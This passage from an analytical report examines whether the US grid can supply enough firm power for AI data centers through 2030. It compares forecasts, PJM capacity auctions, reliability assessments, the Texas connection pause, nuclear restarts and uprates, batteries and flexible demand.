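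SemiAnalysis expects the grid to grow about three times as fast as RAND does, even though this total is close to RAND's 82 GW. SemiAnalysis counts plants on the grid, and RAND's figure for those is only 33 GW over six years, or 5.5 GW a year.

Retirements could explain much of the difference. Before subtracting them, RAND projects 77 GW of new accredited capacity, or 13 GW a year, close to SemiAnalysis's 15 GW. RAND took its retirement dates from August 2024 federal data. If SemiAnalysis expects fewer plants to retire, the two forecasts of new construction are similar.

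SemiAnalysis also expects the US to build over 20 GW a year each of solar and batteries, while RAND's figures average 7 GW a year for solar and 11 GW for batteries. SemiAnalysis's figures are closer to the recent pace of construction.

*The Arithmetic of Availability*, from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, puts the extra capacity available at peak hours at about 118 GW over 2025–2030, higher than either of the other two estimates. This figure counts plants already well along in permitting. It may be too optimistic, because companies also abandon projects at a late stage.

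SemiAnalysis is nevertheless more pessimistic than these numbers suggest. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues find that national headroom is already close to zero and turns negative by 2027. Unlike RAND's 82 GW, headroom accounts for rising demand. Customers other than AI data centers will need much of that 82 GW. *Growing the U.S. Electricity System* (Bean, 2026) cites a forecast that factories, oil and gas producers, buildings and electric vehicles will add about 70 GW to peak demand in five years. Even without new data centers, that would use up most of the 88 GW in SemiAnalysis's forecast.

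Headroom is negative for the country as a whole, but some regions still have room, so some utilities may accept new data centers. According to SemiAnalysis, utilities often struggle to work out their own headroom, and skilled developers can find capacity that others have missed. Grid operators can also accept new customers and run with smaller reserves.

The table shows how RAND's grid-side estimate changes when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

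| Assumption | Net grid capacity added by 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| RAND's estimate | 33 GW |
| All completion rates are five points higher | About 58 GW |
| All completion rates are five points lower | About 7 GW |
| No forecast additions | −2 GW |
| Half of the planned retirements are delayed | 55 GW |
| Batteries earn PJM's rating of 57% everywhere | 20 GW |
| Twice as much solar opens | 38 GW |

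The number of projects that get built matters most, followed by the number of old plants that close. The same is true for PJM. ReliabilityFirst, which oversees reliability in much of PJM's territory, forecasts that PJM may miss its reserve target from 2029 with only its existing and planned plants, but would meet it beyond 2035 if every project in the queue opened.

### What slows new plants

A new plant needs a connection study, permits, equipment and financing, and a delay in any of them can hold up the rest. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) describes connection studies as slow, expensive and often manual, and says large projects may need approval from several agencies, which can take years. RAND estimates that reforms could make 92–297 GW available by 2030, but says faster permits would help little if the connection queues stayed long.

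In PJM, the main obstacles now arise after projects clear the connection queue. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The main reasons were refused permits, late equipment and financing that fell through. Permits accounted for 29% of the changes to PJM project schedules between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply delays for 23%.

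The 24 GW and the 57 GW of projects that now have agreements show that an approved plant is far from certain to open, so estimates such as Niskanen's, which count plants well along in permitting, should be lowered. The two figures don't give a failure rate, because the 24 GW is a total over several years and the 57 GW is a current count.

Waits for equipment now largely determine how quickly gas plants can be built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report waits of three to four years for both gas turbines and step-up transformers, which raise a generator's voltage to the level of the transmission line. The wait used to be about 18 months. As a result, a gas plant that once took about two years to develop now takes at least four, and a combined-cycle plant can take six. A company that starts developing a gas plant in October 2026 is unlikely to have it running before October 2030.

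Bean gives an even longer average wait for gas turbines, around five years in 2025. He also expects their price to reach $600 per kilowatt by 2027, three times the 2019 level. With a five-year wait, a turbine ordered today would arrive in late 2031. Most of the gas capacity that could help the grid by 2030 therefore depends on turbines already ordered.

SemiAnalysis expects less than 10 GW of new gas capacity on the grid in each of 2026 and 2027, with more from 2028. The forecast for those two years is probably the most reliable part of its model, because satellite images show too few plants in an advanced stage of construction for a higher total. The increase from 2028 is less certain, since it depends on companies finishing plants they have barely started.

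Grid equipment is also wearing out. Bean reports that 70% of power transformers in the United States are at least 25 years old and 60% of circuit breakers are at least 30. Utilities replacing them may compete with developers of new power plants for transformers and breakers from the same factories.

Trade disruptions could make the waits longer. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* estimates that disruptions to key parts for grid plants could reduce the net capacity available in 2030 by 7–31%. For the 33 GW, that would be a loss of 2–10 GW. These are illustrative scenarios, not forecasts. But in August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over threats from foreign-made grid equipment. If it restricts imports, buyers may have to wait for the few domestic suppliers.

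### How much solar and batteries add

Solar farms and batteries don't need gas turbines, so they can open sooner. Bean describes solar projects, installed largely by robots, that can be finished in months instead of years. Most new nameplate capacity over the next two years will come from solar and batteries, but it's unclear how much of it will count as firm.

New solar farms add little firm capacity because they produce power mostly at the same hours as existing ones, when the grid already has plenty. In Texas, solar farms have already moved the period of greatest strain on the grid from late afternoon toward sunset, when their output falls.

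Batteries can move some of that power into the evening, and they receive much more credit than solar. The next table applies two sets of ratings to a year in which companies build 20 GW of solar and 20 GW of batteries, roughly the pace SemiAnalysis expects. The first set is PJM's ratings for 2029/30, with four-hour batteries, and the second is the averages implied by RAND's national figures.

| Built in one year | At PJM's ratings | At RAND's average |
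| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 GW of solar | 1.4 GW | 2.4 GW |
| 20 GW of batteries | 11.4 GW | 15.4 GW |
| 40 GW in total | 12.8 GW | 17.8 GW |

Either way, less than half of the nameplate capacity counts as firm, but batteries alone still add more firm capacity than 10 GW of gas plants would. SemiAnalysis is more skeptical of new batteries, though its forecast of 15 GW in 2026 or 2027 seems to depend on them. Less than 10 GW of gas would count for at most 7.5 GW at PJM's best gas rating, and 20 GW of solar would count for about 2.4 GW at RAND's average. Batteries and wind would have to supply at least the remaining 5 GW, and more if old plants retire.

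RAND's average for batteries is higher than PJM's rating largely because of Texas. New plants outside Texas account for only 15 GW of RAND's accredited additions, so at least 35 GW of the 50 GW from batteries must be in Texas. PJM worries most about winter emergencies, which can outlast a four-hour battery. In Texas, batteries help cover the hours after sunset until gas plants can increase their output. ERCOT's *Capacity Demand and Reserves Report* (2025) counted batteries toward the reserve margin for the first time, which partly offset a cut in the credit for wind and solar. ERCOT still warned that its reserves were shrinking.

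Texas batteries may not keep such a high rating. RAND assumed that each type of plant would keep the same rating through 2030, but batteries' ratings fall as more of them come online. New data centers could speed up this decline because they draw power through the night. The grid would stay under strain for longer after sunset, and a four-hour battery would cover less of that time. If batteries' average rating fell from 77% to 50%, RAND's 33 GW would shrink to about 15 GW.

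## What reliability assessments and capacity prices show

SemiAnalysis used a private model to find that the country has almost no headroom left. The organizations responsible for grid reliability publish their own estimates, and PJM's auctions set a price for firm capacity. Neither the estimates nor the prices measure how much power AI developers will lack, though people who expect a power shortage often cite them.

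### How a reliability assessment works

Engineers start with a forecast of demand for every hour of a future year and a list of the plants they expect to be running. They simulate that year many times, with different weather and random breakdowns, and count the days when supply falls short. If 1,000 simulations produce 100 days of shortage in total, the average is 0.1 days a year, which just meets the usual standard of one day in ten years.

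Most disputes about reliability assessments concern the demand forecast and the list of power plants. Both depend on what companies decide to build, so engineers have much less evidence for them than for weather and plant breakdowns, for which they have long records.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. Its latest ten-year outlook is the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026). NERC simulated 2027 and 2029 and checked reserve margins for every year from 2026 through 2030, according to *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, a presentation to federal regulators (Moura and Hegerle, 2026).

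NERC calls an area "high risk" if its planned supply falls short of the reliability standard within five years, and "elevated risk" if it meets the standard but would run short in extreme conditions. It put 13 of its 23 areas in these two groups. MISO, PJM, ERCOT and parts of the Pacific Northwest are at high risk, according to Utility Dive. Shortages in a high-risk area may still be rare, since an area that expected one day of shortage every five years could qualify.

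NERC's forecast of ten-year growth in summer peak demand has quadrupled in three years, from 55 GW in the 2022 edition to 80 GW, 132 GW and now 224 GW. It now forecasts even more growth in winter demand, 246 GW. Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* notes that NERC used industry projections from mid-2025, so its forecast may include some of the speculative requests that inflate utilities' numbers.

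In *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that the risk may be smaller than NERC found. They count more of the new plants that are likely to connect and more of the power that regions can import from each other, and they think the demand forecasts can be too high. They work at Grid Strategies, the consultancy that estimated that utilities overstate data center growth by 25 GW, so their review is not independent support for that estimate.

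NERC's outlook for summer 2026 was much more favorable. Energy Central reports that every area had enough supply for normal conditions, and that new solar, batteries and gas had outpaced demand growth in many regions. The two outlooks are consistent because most of the growth NERC expects from data centers had not yet occurred.

### The Department of Energy's warning for 2030

The US Department of Energy (DOE) went further in July 2025, warning that blackouts could become 100 times more common by 2030 (*Department of Energy Releases Report on Evaluating U.S. Grid Reliability and Security*, 2025). For a grid that only just meets the usual standard, that would mean ten days of shortage a year instead of one day every ten years.

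DOE's warning is conditional on most regions' plans staying as they are: the American Public Power Association quotes it as saying that most regions will face unacceptable risks "if current retirement schedules and incremental additions remain unchanged". The study assumes that plants with 104 GW of capacity will close by 2030. According to Industrial News' *US DOE report warns of widespread grid reliability risks*, it finds that the country will need 100 GW of new supply at peak hours, half of it for data centers.

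Critics quoted in R Street Institute's *Clean energy groups challenge DOE grid reliability report* say that DOE counts too few new plants. DOE's list leaves out an 800 MW nuclear plant in Michigan that was due to reopen within months. The critics also say that DOE's model of gas plants seems to omit the risk that many fail at once, which would make the grid look safer than it is.

DOE's figure for retirements also looks high. If the closing plants had an average rating of 75%, the grid would lose 78 GW of accredited capacity, compared with 44 GW in RAND's estimate. DOE wrote the study partly to guide federal intervention, and it has since used emergency orders to prevent closures like those the study assumes.

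The criticism of DOE's demand forecast is weaker. ENGIE Resources' *DOE: Retirements + Load Growth = Outages* reports that DOE chose 50 GW of new data center demand from a range of 33–109 GW. It calls 50 GW the midpoint, although the midpoint of that range is 71 GW. The more plausible forecasts for AI alone imply 50–150 GW of growth from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, so DOE's figure is now near the low end. DOE's study probably overstates how much supply will disappear and may understate how much power data centers will need.

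### How PJM buys capacity

PJM's auctions are better evidence than these scenarios because plant owners who sell capacity must deliver it. Each auction covers a "delivery year" from June through May.

PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) forecasts peak demand of 165,954 MW for 2028/29. PJM multiplied that peak by 0.9401, a ratio calculated from its reliability simulations, to get a requirement of 156,013 MW of accredited capacity. Utilities that supply their own customers outside the auction committed 10,864 MW.

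Owners of other plants then offer capacity at a price, as do customers who agree to cut their demand when PJM asks. PJM sets in advance the price it will pay at each level of reserves, and it pays more when reserves are thin. It takes the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted offer in an area the same price. If power lines can't carry enough capacity into an area, the price there can be higher.

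PJM normally holds a capacity auction more than three years before the delivery year, but it held the latest one, for 2028/29, only about 23 months ahead. A new gas plant now takes at least four years, so even a very high price could not have brought one into service in time unless its developer had started long before the auction.

| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Price without the cap, simulated | Reserve margin | Target |
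| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | – | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $388.57 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $529.80 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $554.72 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The simulated prices apply to most of PJM's territory, but a few areas would have paid more. The margins include utilities that supply their own customers. Without those utilities, PJM bought 134,478 MW in the 2027/28 auction, for a margin of 14.4%. With their supply included, PJM was 6,517 MW short of its requirement. PJM says this was the first time an auction had missed the requirement since the system began in 2007.

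For 2028/29 the deficit grew slightly, to 6,831 MW, although PJM bought almost 4 GW more capacity. New plants and uprates supplied only 525 MW of the increase. PJM attributes most of it to higher accreditation ratings and to fewer plants staying out of the auction. Higher ratings also raised the requirement, which grew by 3.6 GW while forecast peak demand grew by only 1.4 GW.

### What the price cap hides

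After capacity prices jumped in 2025/26, PJM and the governors of its 13 states agreed on a price cap, and all three auctions since have ended at the cap. PJM simulated the latest auction with the same offers but no cap. The bill rose from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion, but PJM got only 77 MW more capacity, because it had already accepted nearly everything on offer in the real auction.

The cap therefore saved customers about $13 billion without losing much capacity for that year, but it may do more harm later. PJM says a cap can reduce investment, and PJM doesn't know what owners would have offered if they had expected higher prices. Once the price reaches the cap, it also can't rise as supply gets tighter. The price fell slightly from 2027/28 to 2028/29 because the cap was lower, while the simulated price without a cap rose by 5%.

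Either price would add little to an AI developer's costs. A data center that adds 1 GW to the peak needs about 0.94 GW of accredited capacity, which costs around $110 million a year at the cap and $190 million at the simulated price. By comparison, Epoch AI's model site with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year.

### How much of the bill comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes to data centers $29.4 billion, or 46%, of capacity costs in the four auctions for 2025/26 through 2028/29 (Phillips, *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*). Its preliminary estimate for the latest auction alone was $6.3 billion, or 38% (Phillips, *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*).

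Extra demand, even if it is only forecast, raises the price of all the capacity PJM buys, including what it buys for households. The 46% and 38% shares therefore don't measure how much of PJM's capacity data centers use.

SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), based on a six-month effort to rebuild the model PJM uses to set its requirement, estimates that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis shares the method only with subscribers and sells access to the rebuilt model, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. PJM did change how it rates plants for 2025/26, when prices rose ninefold, so data center demand may not explain the whole increase.

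PJM plans to hold its next auction, for 2029/30, from December 9 to 15, 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and state consumer advocates want it delayed until PJM removes data centers from the forecast. The monitor warned that including them could add $5–10 billion to the bill. PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would hurt reliability and that the price cap, which also applies to this auction, will protect customers.

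### The emergency procurement

PJM plans to address the deficit with a one-time purchase of capacity from new sources, called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. The White House and the 13 governors had asked for such a purchase by September 2026, as the blogger mestes recounts in *Anatomy of a Delay*. On September 29, one day before bidding was due to open, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly over who should pay.

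Sellers could get contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt per day, almost exactly the price in PJM's simulation without a cap. Under the new schedule in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), bids are due from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and results on May 10. New plants would have until the 2032/33 delivery year to open, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. The procurement is meant to fill a deficit calculated for 2028/29, but much of the capacity may arrive too late for that year.

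The deficit may also be much smaller than the auction suggested, and PJM will recalculate it before buying anything. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think PJM may need as little as 630 MW, down from about 6,800 MW, because utilities have lowered their demand forecasts for large customers (Howland 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

The deficit can change this much because it is a small difference between two large numbers. PJM would have met its full requirement for 2028/29 if its forecast peak had been 7.3 GW (4.4%) lower. Delaying a few data centers from 2028 to 2029 could account for much of that reduction.

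The lower forecasts need as much scrutiny as the higher ones did. PJM's amended plan would charge utilities and other electricity suppliers according to the expected growth in large-customer demand in their areas, so utilities now have a reason to forecast less growth. Some data centers may also have dropped out of the 2028 forecast only because their equipment or grid connections will be late. If so, the smaller deficit understates the shortage.

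### Federal rules for large customers

PJM also proposed connecting data centers that brought no new capacity if they agreed to cut their demand shortly before an emergency. FERC rejected the proposal on October 9, 2026, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. FERC found that the rules would intrude on states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large customers.

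FERC did approve a registry of customers that use 50 MW or more, which will record where each one is, how quickly its demand will grow and who supplies its capacity. The registry should improve PJM's forecasts by making duplicate projects easier to find. But the rejection leaves PJM without a region-wide rule for connecting data centers faster in return for flexibility. Four months earlier, FERC had ordered grid operators to defend or reform their treatment of large customers.

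A few days later PJM had to prepare for tight supply even though the October weather was mild and demand was below its annual peak. Unusual warmth for the season coincided with maintenance at many plants. DOE issued an emergency order for October 13–16 that let PJM direct plants to run and, as a last resort, call on customers' backup generators.

### Texas stops approving connections

Texas shows that an interconnection queue can be a poor guide to future demand. By July 2026, large customers had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Power Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The data center requests, about 427 GW, were more than twice the 165 GW at the top of the plausible range for AI nationwide at the end of 2030. They had roughly tripled in nine months. ERCOT's peak demand record rose much less, from 85.5 GW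 to 91.1 GW, as Casper (2026) reports in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

But even if developers built only 5% of the requested data centers, the facilities would need 21 GW, almost a quarter of the new record.

Texas has begun to separate serious projects from speculative ones. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas and to show that they have money and a site before ERCOT studies their project. In February 2026, state regulators also set minimum standards for the information a utility must provide before ERCOT adds a project to its demand forecast.

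ERCOT planned to use a study called "Batch Zero" to decide how much power the grid could give each project in the first group. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most developers had until July 24 to deposit $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. Under draft rules, a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and lose 80% of the remaining deposit. The amount of power covered by those deposits would be much better evidence of demand than the 474 GW.

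But on August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and state regulators to audit every data center in the queue and stop approving connections until they finished. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, as Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that the order may not cover data centers that rely entirely on their own power plants, or those in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT.

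In September Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centers. Regulators resumed issuing them in November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. They soon gave SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, but an air permit doesn't provide a grid connection. ERCOT was still working on the audit on December 3, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). It plans to finish by December 10 and present the findings on December 17.

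The pause may continue after the audit ends. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centers until lawmakers pass stricter rules. She takes office in January, and the legislature's regular session lasts until the end of May. A moratorium through May would extend the delay to about ten months for projects that need approval from ERCOT.

That matters nationally because Texas accounts for 69 GW of the 82 GW that RAND expects the country to add by 2030. NERC also rates Texas as high risk, because demand there can grow faster than supply even if the state builds a lot. But the pause could keep AI developers from using new Texas capacity even if it gets built.

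### Missing reserves and missing data centers

PJM's auctions are strong evidence that firm capacity is scarce. PJM calculated the 6.8 GW deficit for 2028/29 by assuming that the data centers in its forecast would be connected, and every customer in the region shares the extra risk, so the deficit does not mean that 6.8 GW of data centers would be without power.

That risk alone would do little harm to AI developers. If shortages became ten times more common than the standard allows, PJM would expect one a year. A data center that shut down for that whole day would lose 0.3% of its computing time for the year. Even with DOE's hundredfold increase, it would lose less than 3%.

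Developers lose far more when officials respond to scarcity by refusing connections, as Texas has done. A 1 GW site that waits ten months loses ten months of computing. ERCOT's reserve margin doesn't include that loss, and could even improve because fewer new customers would be using power. Officials have said the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment, according to Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*. If ERCOT removes the delayed projects from that forecast, Texas could appear to have more spare power.

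## Fast additions: nuclear restarts, uprates, delayed retirements, storage and flexible demand

Because a new gas plant takes at least four years, extra power for 2028 has to come mostly from existing plants, batteries, or customers who agree to use less when the grid is most strained. The possible gains range from about 2 GW for reopened reactors to 76 GW for flexible demand, but the largest estimates are the least tested.

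### Restarting closed reactors

Three US nuclear plants that closed between 2019 and 2022 may restart by early 2029. Their buildings, turbines and grid connections are still in place. Each owner has to repair the equipment, bring back trained staff, buy fuel and ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to restore the plant's license to operate. KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* reports that the three plants have a combined capacity of 2.25 GW and are backed by up to $4.4 billion in federal loans.

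| Plant | Capacity | Owner | Main buyer | Planned return | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | Holtec | Two rural cooperatives | By March 2027 | Fuel loaded, not yet generating |
| Crane, Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island 1) | 835 MW | Constellation | Microsoft | 2027 | Environmental review finished |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | NextEra | Google | Early 2029 | Financing complete |

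Palisades is closest to restarting, and it shows that an old plant can have problems its owner didn't expect. Holtec first planned to generate power in the autumn of 2025. Inspections then revealed cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). In September 2026 a fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees after workers placed it in the reactor, and Holtec had to build a special machine to retrieve it.

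In late October, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said Palisades might start as soon as the end of November, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026). But World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that on November 30 the reactor had only reached cold shutdown, with its fuel loaded and its lid bolted on. Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat the reactor, start the nuclear reaction, connect the generator to the grid and gradually raise the power.

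The NRC has also found that workers in two departments may fear retaliation if they report safety problems. An independent team will report on this in January and interview workers again in February, according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026). Holtec's contract requires it to sell power by March 1, which leaves little time to deal with another unexpected problem. But a delay of a few more months would hardly change the supply in 2028.

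Crane's main difficulty was connecting to the grid. In June 2026 FERC let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia to Crane (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). These rights allow a plant to deliver that much firm power to PJM's grid. The NRC finished its environmental review in September and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026).

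Constellation expects to spend $1.6 billion on Crane, or about $1.9 billion per gigawatt, well under half of SemiAnalysis's estimate for an off-grid gas plant. Palisades has needed more public help. The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?* lists a $1.5 billion federal loan guarantee, $300 million from Michigan and $1.3 billion in federal subsidies for the cooperatives that will buy the power. KSL quotes some critics who object to spending public money on projects that private buyers want anyway, and others who would rather spend it on making reactors safer.

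Not all of the restarts will free up power for AI. Two cooperatives will take all of Palisades' output, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). Google will buy most of Duane Arnold's output and plans a data center nearby, so little of that power will be left for other developers. Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026) reports that an Iowa cooperative will get only about 50 MW.

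At PJM's 96% rating for reactors, the three plants would supply about 2.2 GW of firm capacity. US AI data centers will probably need another 8–20 GW each year through 2028, so the restarts would cover between one and three months of that growth. Few other closed US reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

### Getting more from running reactors

An uprate is a licensed increase in the output of a reactor that already runs. The reactor produces more heat, which makes more steam, which lets the generator produce more electricity. The NRC sorts uprates into three types, which it lists in NRC's *Pending Applications for Power Uprates*:

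- "Measurement uncertainty recapture" adds less than 2%. The owner installs more precise instruments, which let operators run the reactor closer to its existing safety limit.
- A "stretch" uprate adds up to about 7%, mostly by changing settings and using spare margin in the equipment.
- An "extended" uprate adds up to about 20%, and usually requires new turbines, pumps, transformers or other large parts.

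Reactor owners have told the NRC when they plan to apply for power uprates. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists 32 applications, 20 of them for extended uprates.

| Year of planned application | Applications | Added electric capacity | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 3 | 335 MW | 335 MW |
| 2027 | 16 | 875 MW | 1,210 MW |
| 2028 | 6 | 635 MW | 1,845 MW |
| 2029–2032 | 7 | 577 MW | 2,422 MW |

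Uprates add power well after owners apply for them. The nuclear industry has proposed a 12-month NRC review for extended uprates, according to *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a white paper from its trade association, NEI. Owners then install large parts while the reactor is down for refueling, which happens every 18 to 24 months. If the whole process takes two to three years, uprates on this list would add at most 0.3 GW by the end of 2028 and 1.2–1.8 GW by the end of 2030.

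That is far below the government's goals of 2.5 GW of additional nuclear capacity by 2027 and 5 GW by 2029 (The Vanguard USA, *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*). Restarts and applications already under review could narrow the gap, but all 32 expected uprates would provide less than half of the 5 GW.

AI developers have started to pay for uprates. In October 2026, Google signed a 20-year contract for 890 MW from upgrades at 11 Constellation reactors. The first upgrade is due by 2028 and the last before the end of 2032. *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion, which is about $4.8 billion per gigawatt. Amazon has backed an expansion of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The expansion will add 190 MW between 2030 and 2032, according to FOX 5 DC's *Amazon,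 Constellation back expansion of Maryland’s only nuclear plant*.

These deals can add less new power than their size suggests. Google also agreed to buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants, which adds nothing to the grid's supply. At Calvert Cliffs, more than $3 billion will go into the whole 1,790 MW plant, so most of the money pays to keep old equipment running. The federal government has offered the power company Vistra up to $4.2 billion for three plants where uprates will add only 433 MW. The amount is that large partly because the same work supports another 20 years of operation. Constellation (2026) has also signed a conditional federal loan agreement, for up to $5 billion.

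### Keeping old plants open

RAND expects plants with 44 GW of accredited capacity to close in 2025–2030, and estimates that delaying half of those closures would leave the grid with 22 GW more in 2030. Most of the plants burn coal. Delaying closures requires no new turbines or connection studies, so it is the quickest large source of firm capacity.

DOE can force such delays under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary order a plant to run during an emergency. If the order conflicts with environmental rules, it lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it. DOE had mostly used this power during storms and heat waves. In May 2025, it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan (1,420 MW), which was days from its planned closure, to stay open. It then did the same for two oil and gas units (760 MW) at Eddystone, near Philadelphia. By the end of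 2025, it had also ordered coal units in Washington State, Indiana and Colorado to stay available.

Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, reported a net cost of $80 million from late May through September 2025. That is about $430 per megawatt per day, more than PJM's capped price of $325 for accredited capacity. FERC allowed Consumers to recover the cost from customers across much of the Midwest. That price would be trivial for an AI developer waiting for a connection, but the developer doesn't pay it directly, and an order doesn't reserve the power for data centers.

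Keeping a plant open prevents a loss of firm capacity but doesn't add to what the grid has today. It counts as a gain only against a forecast that has already subtracted the plant. RAND's forecast did that, so adding back 22 GW makes sense there. SemiAnalysis expects the grid to grow faster than RAND does, perhaps because it assumes fewer closures, so adding the same 22 GW to its forecast could count those plants twice.

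Crane may be another case. Its 760 MW of transferred connection rights matches the size of the Eddystone units that DOE ordered to stay open, so the rights probably came from those units. If so, the reactor will take over the older plant's place on the grid, and an analyst shouldn't count both in full.

The main doubt is how long old plants can keep running on temporary orders. An owner that doesn't know whether its plant will run for another 90 days has little reason to buy major parts or hire staff, and a neglected plant breaks down more often. A new president could also stop renewing the orders in January 2029. Owners can avoid some of this uncertainty by postponing closures themselves for several years at a time, and high capacity prices give them a reason to. RAND says planners also have to weigh the health and environmental effects of older plants.

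### Batteries

Batteries store electricity when the grid has plenty and release it when the grid is under strain. Developers can build a large one in about a year once they have a site and a grid connection. Texas went from almost no batteries in 2020 to a combined output of 8.6 GW by October 2025, according to Works in Progress.

Connecting a battery to the grid can take longer than building it. The median wait for a US power plant to connect had reached 55 months by 2023, up from less than 20 months in 2005. Texas connects projects faster than other grids do because it lets a plant connect before every grid upgrade is finished, provided the plant cuts its output when the lines are full.

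The credit for batteries can fall steeply as a region adds more of them. For example, suppose demand peaks at 100 GW at 7 p.m. and is 2 GW lower for each hour before or after. The first batteries only have to cover the top of the peak, but later ones have to reduce demand over a much longer part of the evening, which takes far more stored energy per gigawatt.

| Four-hour batteries in the region | Energy stored | Remaining peak | Credit for the latest batteries |
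| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 8 GW | 32 GWh | 92 GW | 100% (8 GW added, peak falls by 8 GW) |
| 18 GW | 72 GWh | 88 GW | 40% (10 GW added, peak falls by 4 GW) |
| 32 GW | 128 GWh | 84 GW | 29% (14 GW added, peak falls by 4 GW) |

With 18 GW of batteries, for example, demand exceeds 88 GW for 12 hours, by 6 GW on average. Covering that takes 72 GWh, all the energy the batteries hold. Real grids vary more than this, because the shape of demand changes daily and solar farms can narrow the evening peak. PJM still gives a four-hour battery a 57% credit, so most US regions have not reached the bottom row. Batteries that run for eight or more hours keep more of their credit but cost more.

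RAND's supply forecast already includes 65 GW of new batteries, or about 11 GW a year, so only batteries beyond those should count as an extra source. If companies build 20 GW a year from 2026, roughly the pace SemiAnalysis expects, the excess is about 27 GW by the end of 2028 and 46 GW by the end of 2030. If 29% to 57% of that counts as firm capacity, it would provide 8–16 GW in 2028 and 13–26 GW in 2030. RAND used a different method and got a similar result, estimating that attaching batteries to every solar and wind farm could add up to 30 GW by 2030.

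Building 20 GW a year depends on finding enough grid connections, but the recent pace of construction makes that rate more plausible than most other forecasts for 2030.

### Using the grid's spare hours

Utilities build their systems for a few hours of peak demand. Works in Progress reports that 42% of capacity in Texas went unused half the time in 2024. A data center that cuts its grid use during the worst hours could use some of that capacity for the rest of the year.

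In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues estimated how much new demand could fit this way. They studied 22 areas that serve 95% of US demand. For each area, they added a constant new load to the hourly demand of past years and cut the new load whenever the total exceeded the highest demand that planners were prepared to serve. They raised the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity it would use in a year without cuts.

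For example, suppose planners are prepared to serve up to 50 GW of demand in an area, and a developer adds 2 GW of data centers. Everyone else's demand exceeds 48 GW for 40 hours a year, by an average of 1 GW. If the data centers cut their use by that excess during those hours, they give up 40 GWh a year, or 0.23% of the 17,520 GWh they would use at full power. The area can then serve them without a new power plant.

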